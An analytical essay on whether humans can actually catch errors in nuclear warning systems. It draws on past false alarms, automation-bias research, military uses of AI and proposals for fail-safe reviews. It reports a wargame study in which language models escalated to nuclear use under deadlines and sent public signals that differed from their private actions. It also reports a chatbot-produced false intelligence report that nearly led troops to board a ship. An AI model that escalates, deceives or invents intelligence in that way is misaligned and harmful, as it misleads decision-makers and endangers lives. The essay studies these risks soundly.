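On the morning of 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD's warning centre inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado, at Strategic Air Command in Nebraska and at the Pentagon all showed the same massive Soviet missile attack. The attack was a scenario designed to look realistic for tests and training, and it had got into the computer that handled live warnings. The Texas National Security Review article calls the mistake inexplicable.

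Officers opened a threat assessment conference, the second of three levels of emergency call. Missile crews received a preliminary warning. About ten fighters took off, as did the president's emergency command aircraft, without the president aboard. Meanwhile, NORAD's staff contacted the sensor sites directly and learned that neither the radars nor the satellites had detected any missiles. The officers ended the alert after about six minutes.

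Robert Gates, later secretary of defense, writes in his memoirs that a military aide phoned Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning to report that the Soviets had launched a couple of hundred missiles. The aide then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling Carter when the aide phoned a third time to say that other warning systems showed no missiles. Gates blames exercise tapes, which points to the false alarm of November 1979, but that alarm came in mid-morning, Washington time. If the calls happened as Gates describes, they fit a night in June 1980 better.

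### The faulty chip, 1980

At about 2:30 a.m. Washington time on 3 June 1980, screens at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later they showed more. The command sent bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines and called NORAD, which had no sign of an attack. The screens cleared, then showed land-based missiles. The Pentagon's screens showed a different attack. An airborne command post took off in the Pacific.

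Officers concluded within minutes that the attack was not real. The numbers changed without any pattern, the command posts' screens did not match, and the sensor sites had detected nothing.

The fault was in the link between NORAD and the other command posts. NORAD's equipment constantly sent test messages to show that the lines were working. These had the format of a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A chip worth less than a dollar failed and began turning some of the zeros into twos, so that "000" might arrive as "002" or "200". Engineers kept the equipment running to find the fault, and on 6 June it produced another false attack warning. Bomber crews started their engines again. Afterwards NORAD changed the test messages so that they no longer looked like attack warnings.

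The 1980 error was easier to catch because the warnings it produced made no sense. The false attack displayed in 1979 was coherent and looked the same at every command post, so officers could expose it only by bypassing the computer and asking the people who ran the sensors.

### Petrov's judgement, 1983

On the night of 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of a bunker south of Moscow that received data from the Soviet Union's new early-warning satellites. Soon after midnight, the system showed one American missile launch and then four more, and gave the warning its highest reliability rating. Staff watching the satellite images could not see a missile, but poor light might have hidden one. Ground radars could not detect real missiles for at least another ten minutes.

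Petrov told his superiors within about five minutes that it was a false alarm. He reasoned that the United States would not start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and he did not trust the new system. He later said the odds that he was right were about even. The radars detected no missiles. Investigators concluded that the satellite had picked up sunlight reflected from high clouds.

Petrov, who is often credited with preventing a nuclear war, did not command any missiles. If he had reported the attack as real, his superiors would still have had to decide what to do, and they could have waited to see whether radar confirmed it. But relations with Washington were terrible that month, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, and nobody knows what his superiors would have done. Most of the detail comes from Petrov, who told his story publicly only after the Soviet Union collapsed.

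### What a few lucky outcomes can prove

The three cases show that a warning system can report an attack that isn't happening, for reasons its designers did not foresee. People can catch the error in minutes, but forces can start to move before anyone does. In both American cases, people caught the error because they had a second source of information. Petrov had to rely on what he knew about nuclear strategy and the weaknesses of his equipment.

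The people who caught these errors were officers, not heads of government. They knew the machines and could check what their screens showed, which a president on a secure phone line cannot do. The most important human control came from people ranked well below the leader officials usually mean when they promise a human decision. A false warning has reached a president at least once. In January 1995, Russian radar operators detected a Norwegian research rocket that resembled a submarine-launched missile, and aides activated President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase.

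The three cases are too few to show how reliable the human check is. Suppose every serious false alarm has the same chance, *p*, of ending in a mistaken launch. The chance that three alarms all end harmlessly is then (1 − *p*)³. Even if *p* were one half, all three would end harmlessly one time in eight. At the usual 5% significance level, three harmless outcomes rule out only values of *p* above 63%.

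A larger sample can still leave a high annual risk possible. Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater reported in October 1980 that American officers had held 147 calls over 18 months to evaluate a possible missile threat. If all 147 alarms were equally dangerous, their harmless outcomes would rule out values of *p* above 2%. But at 2% per alarm and about 98 alarms a year, the chance of a mistaken launch within a year would still be 86%. Decades more without a mistaken launch lower the limit further, but only for the equipment and procedures in use during that time, so a system that uses AI would need a new record.

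### Where the military uses AI now

Shanahan reports that in March 2025 General Cotton told senators that STRATCOM "will use" AI and machine learning to speed up decisions, and that AI would remain subordinate to human authority. A year later his successor said that "AI and ML are now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission" and are used to analyse and interpret "vast data streams", according to the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). The statement does not specify which streams, and STRATCOM's mission includes a lot of planning, intelligence and administration, so it does not establish that AI helps to judge missile warnings.

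Other accounts of AI in NC3 systems conflict. In September 2025, Shanahan found no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into these systems. But according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration*, simpler forms of AI are already used in early-warning sensors and elsewhere. The two probably define "AI" differently. Software that sorts radar tracks by statistical rules has existed for a long time, and it poses a different kind of risk from a language model that writes assessments.

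Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, judge that nuclear operations are "taking a back seat" in the Pentagon's adoption of AI. They report some progress in using AI to protect NC3 from cyberattack, but more effort going into intelligence analysis, planning and office work. CBS News' *How the military is using AI in war* reports that an internal Pentagon memo hinted Anthropic's AI was in use in areas that included nuclear weapons and missile defence. "Nuclear weapons" could mean anything from modelling how old warheads age to drafting strike options. The Federation of American Scientists says the government already uses AI for the modelling.

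The military also wants to use AI for warning. Agahi reports that the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, plans to combine satellite, radar and intelligence data and find connections that analysts might miss. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing software for the Space Force that would filter out false missile tracks based on an object's speed, shape and altitude.

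Under General Neuman's proposal, AI would choose the route for a president's message after the president had made a decision. A bad choice could delay or lose an order but could not create one, because crews would still check the codes, so the risk is mainly to the "always" requirement. A route through equipment an enemy had compromised would be worse, since the enemy might learn that an order was coming.

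Writing about military work in general, the National Security Commission on AI said in 2021 that data usually passes through a series of people between the sensor and whoever can shoot, and that AI would automate some of the stages they handle. People at those stages caught the errors in 1979 and 1980.

### Do people check what a machine tells them?

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of error it causes: failing to act because the machine gave no alert, and acting on advice that is wrong. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice when it deserves trust. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* overrode their combat system, which had correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian, and shot the aircraft down, killing all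 290 people on board.

Kahn and colleagues studied whether military training makes people better at judging when to trust a machine. In May 2025 they invited 529 cadets on a compulsory course at West Point, the US Army's academy, to join an experiment, and 236 completed the experiment. The cadets tried to identify a military target, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers compared them with 702 members of the public from nine countries, similar in age and education, who had done the same task. The cadets were less prone to bias and trusted the algorithm more appropriately.

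This is encouraging, but the study cannot prove that training made the difference. Cadets differ from civilians in other ways, and those who volunteered for a little course credit may differ from those who didn't. The task was also a survey question that took minutes and had no consequences. The results are more relevant to the officers who assess a warning, some of whom were once cadets like these, than to the president, who may have had no military training.

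A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, reported a finding that is more troubling for missile warning. People made more errors of over-reliance with a machine that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Warning staff in 1980 dealt with dubious signals all the time and were used to doubting their screens. If AI removes most false alarms, the ones that remain will be rarer and more convincing, and the staff who see them will have had less practice at doubting them.

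Research on chatbots supports this. Defense One (2026) describes a January study by researchers at Wharton, the University of Pennsylvania's business school, which found that people using language models spent less and less time checking the results. Some relied on the model's judgement even when they knew it was wrong, which the researchers called "cognitive surrender". Petrov relied partly on gut feeling, and Defense One also quotes a warning that such tools can discourage experienced analysts from using "gut feeling" to recognise rare exceptions.

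The Federation of American Scientists worries that a human in the loop who defers to the machine could end up merely observing its decisions. A strike would still need the president's order, but that requirement would provide little control in practice if presidents approved whatever the system recommended.

### Language models in a simulated nuclear crisis

If a language model helped to draft a president's options, its tendencies would matter. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), a study at King's College London, tested three models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played the leader of a nuclear-armed superpower in six games against each of the other two and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

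On every turn, each player assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models saw a description of each option but no number showing its level of escalation. Occasionally the game simulated an accident by replacing a player's action with a more aggressive one, and only that player knew it was accidental.

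No model accommodated its opponent or withdrew, though some reduced the level of violence. Payne found no sign that a taboo on nuclear weapons restrained the models. Full strategic nuclear attacks were rare but occurred, and threats more often provoked escalation than compliance.

Deadlines changed the results. Claude won all its open-ended games against the other models but only a third of those with a deadline. GPT-5.2 won none of its open-ended games and 75% of those with a deadline. Payne describes one model that seemed passive when it had unlimited time but became "a calculated hawk", willing to use strategic nuclear weapons, when it faced defeat by a deadline.

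These games are weak evidence about what a president would do. The models played the leaders rather than advising one, and the game rewarded winning. The companies have since released newer models, which may behave differently. Payne did not have people play the same games, so the results do not show whether human players would have been more cautious. He cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues that compared models with national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis and found the models significantly more aggressive.

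The effect of deadlines is more directly relevant to nuclear decisions, because a president deciding whether to launch under attack faces a deadline. If a model's advice depends heavily on whether its instructions mention a time limit, the person who writes those instructions influences the president's options, and the president may not know the instructions exist.

### A false report about a Chinese ship

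The closest real example so far comes from the war with Iran. In spring 2026, an intelligence report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Armed personnel prepared to board the ship, and aircraft were already in the air. CNN's Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the incident that September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

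The report was false. Schuler (2026) writes in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* that an analyst at Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report. Officials called off the operation only after looking more closely at the underlying intelligence.

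CNN relied on four anonymous sources, one of whom said the episode "almost started a war". That may be an exaggeration, since boarding a ship does not necessarily lead to war. CNN could not establish what the ship was actually carrying. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions, and Central Command, which runs US forces in the Middle East, did not immediately respond to the news agency AFP, whose report ran in The Straits Times as *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

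If the account is right, people were in the loop at every step. An analyst asked the question and sent out the report, commanders ordered the operation, and armed personnel would have boarded the ship. Yet several of them missed the error because the standard format hid where the claim had come from. Like the 1979 error, it was coherent and plausible, and officials exposed it by going back to the source. Kahn and colleagues note that AI errors are now often plausible falsehoods, whereas an older machine might have failed obviously.

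The incident shows how AI could affect a nuclear decision without being part of NC3, although it did not involve nuclear forces or a missile warning and the officials had time to take a second look. Officers consider the international situation when they judge a warning, and ordinary intelligence reports shape their view of it. A false report that Russia was moving its leaders into shelters, for example, could make a false missile warning more believable an hour later. Shanahan warns that nuclear decision-makers may not know that AI has shaped their understanding in this way.

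The strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which killed more than 150 people, is much weaker evidence from the same war. Agahi cites it as an example of the danger of relying on AI assessments without checking the intelligence behind them. But former officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign blamed human error, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026).

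### Could better information give people more control?

Defenders of AI in warning systems can point out that the old methods failed too, and that software might have caught some of the errors sooner. In Agahi's examples, a program could compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, or detect sensor readings that look like a malfunction. A check for impossible patterns in the missile counts might well have flagged the faulty chip in 1980.

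The 1979 alarm is a harder case. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* argues that an AI combining all the sensor data would almost certainly have taken the training tape for a real attack, because a realistic tape contains everything a real attack would produce. The article concludes that only something able to look beyond the sensor data could have recognised the error. That conclusion holds if the AI received its data from the contaminated computer. But the NORAD staff needed only an uncontaminated connection to the sensors, and a program with its own direct link to each radar could also have noticed that the radar data did not match the alarm. How the sensors are connected may matter more than whether a person or a program compares the data.

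That also limits the protection that independent sensors give, because an officer who sees only one program's combined assessment has one source, not the two they would have if they could see the satellite and radar data separately.

Faster analysis could give the president a little more time. In Blair's timeline, software that did the warning staff's work instantly would save about three minutes, giving the president about 13 minutes instead of ten. But it would also remove the time people have to question the machine's output. It would be safer to have the software sort the data and let the staff use the time saved to check the results.

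In a slower crisis, the gain could be larger. A president who gets new options in minutes, as General Cotton hoped, has longer to think about them, unless people treat the faster answer as a reason to decide faster. The Arms Control Association fears they might, and warns that the speed of AI could endanger human oversight of both the decision and the plans behind it.

The president can wait, because the submarines would survive an attack. This is the reply that depends least on trusting a machine. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* goes further and argues that nobody can assess the risks of AI in nuclear command without considering the forces it serves. If a country had no vulnerable missiles in silos, a false warning would be less dangerous, because the country would have nothing it needed to launch in a hurry. The article does not take a position on whether the United States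 should give up its silo-based missiles.

This reply has two weaknesses. First, waiting for explosions would expose a false missile warning, but not a false intelligence report in a regional war, where a president might consider striking first. Second, both Shanahan and the Texas National Security Review article raise the possibility that AI might eventually help an enemy find submarines at sea. If submarines became easier to find, a president could no longer be so sure that they would survive, and the pressure to launch quickly would return.

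### How could anyone test the promise?

Officials promise to keep a human in the loop but have not published a way to check whether that human could catch a mistake. Several proposals would help to create one.

A fail-safe review is a broad, independent and regular examination of whether nuclear weapons and related systems are safe from accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. In *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (Nuclear Threat Initiative, September 2026), Isabelle Williams calls for a new generation of such reviews in every nuclear-armed country. Earlier reviews could assume that systems mostly behave as designed, that testing can validate a technology, and that human judgement remains central. Williams thinks AI may have undermined all three assumptions.

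The Federation of American Scientists' memo proposes a more technical standard. The Pentagon, STRATCOM and the agency that maintains the warheads would use data like that in real operations to measure how often a model invents content. They would also test how tired, distracted or pressured operators behave with the model, and simulate attacks on the system and its users. The operator tests matter most for human control because they would show how often the person and the machine together make errors.

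Shanahan wants leaders to require explicit disclosure whenever generative AI has contributed to an assessment that supports nuclear options. He also calls for studies of how AI in ordinary military systems could influence nuclear decisions, so that leaders know where to look.

*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* recommends that countries limit their own use of AI. It describes an application as less risky if the stakes are low, people have time to review the output, evaluators have clear criteria for success, and operators can isolate the system if it fails. Planning a cruise missile's flight path in peacetime meets these standards fairly well, but judging a missile warning meets them badly. The stakes are extremely high, people have only minutes to review the output, and there has never been a real attack to test the system against.

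| Proposal | What it would reveal | Would it have caught the false report on the ship? |
|---|---|---|
| Independent fail-safe review | Weak points across nuclear and related systems | Only if reviewers included ordinary intelligence tools |
| Federation of American Scientists' test standard | How often a system and its operators make mistakes | No, because it covers only nuclear systems |
| Shanahan's disclosure rule | Whether AI helped to produce an assessment | Only if the rule covered all intelligence reports |
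| Self-imposed limits on AI | Which uses a government considers too risky | Only if they covered intelligence analysis |

The disclosure rule would probably cost the least and could start soonest. It would prompt readers to check the source, which is how people caught the errors of 1979, 1980 and 2026. But it would not prevent errors, and a label on every document soon becomes easy to ignore.

Analysts disagree about whether governments could agree on such safeguards. Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that agreements must turn the principle of human launch authority into operational safeguards. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* argues that agreements to limit AI would be impossible to verify. Satellites can count missile silos, but inspectors would have to see a computer's code to know what it does, and a government could easily disguise that code.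 Governments could still compare procedures and describe their tests to one another, which would build some confidence but would not prove compliance.

Congress required a fail-safe review in the defence act for fiscal 2022, and the 2022 posture review committed the United States to an independent examination of the weapons, their command system and the warning system. The Pentagon does not appear to have published the findings, so outsiders cannot tell whether the reviewers considered AI. Congress wrote the requirement in 2021, before ChatGPT existed and more than four years before STRATCOM's commander called AI integral to the command's mission.

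A new review could deliberately recreate the 1979 false alarm. In an exercise, testers would feed a realistic false attack into the warning system without telling the staff on duty. They would record how often the staff recognized that the attack was false, how long this took, and whether it happened before an officer would have called the president.
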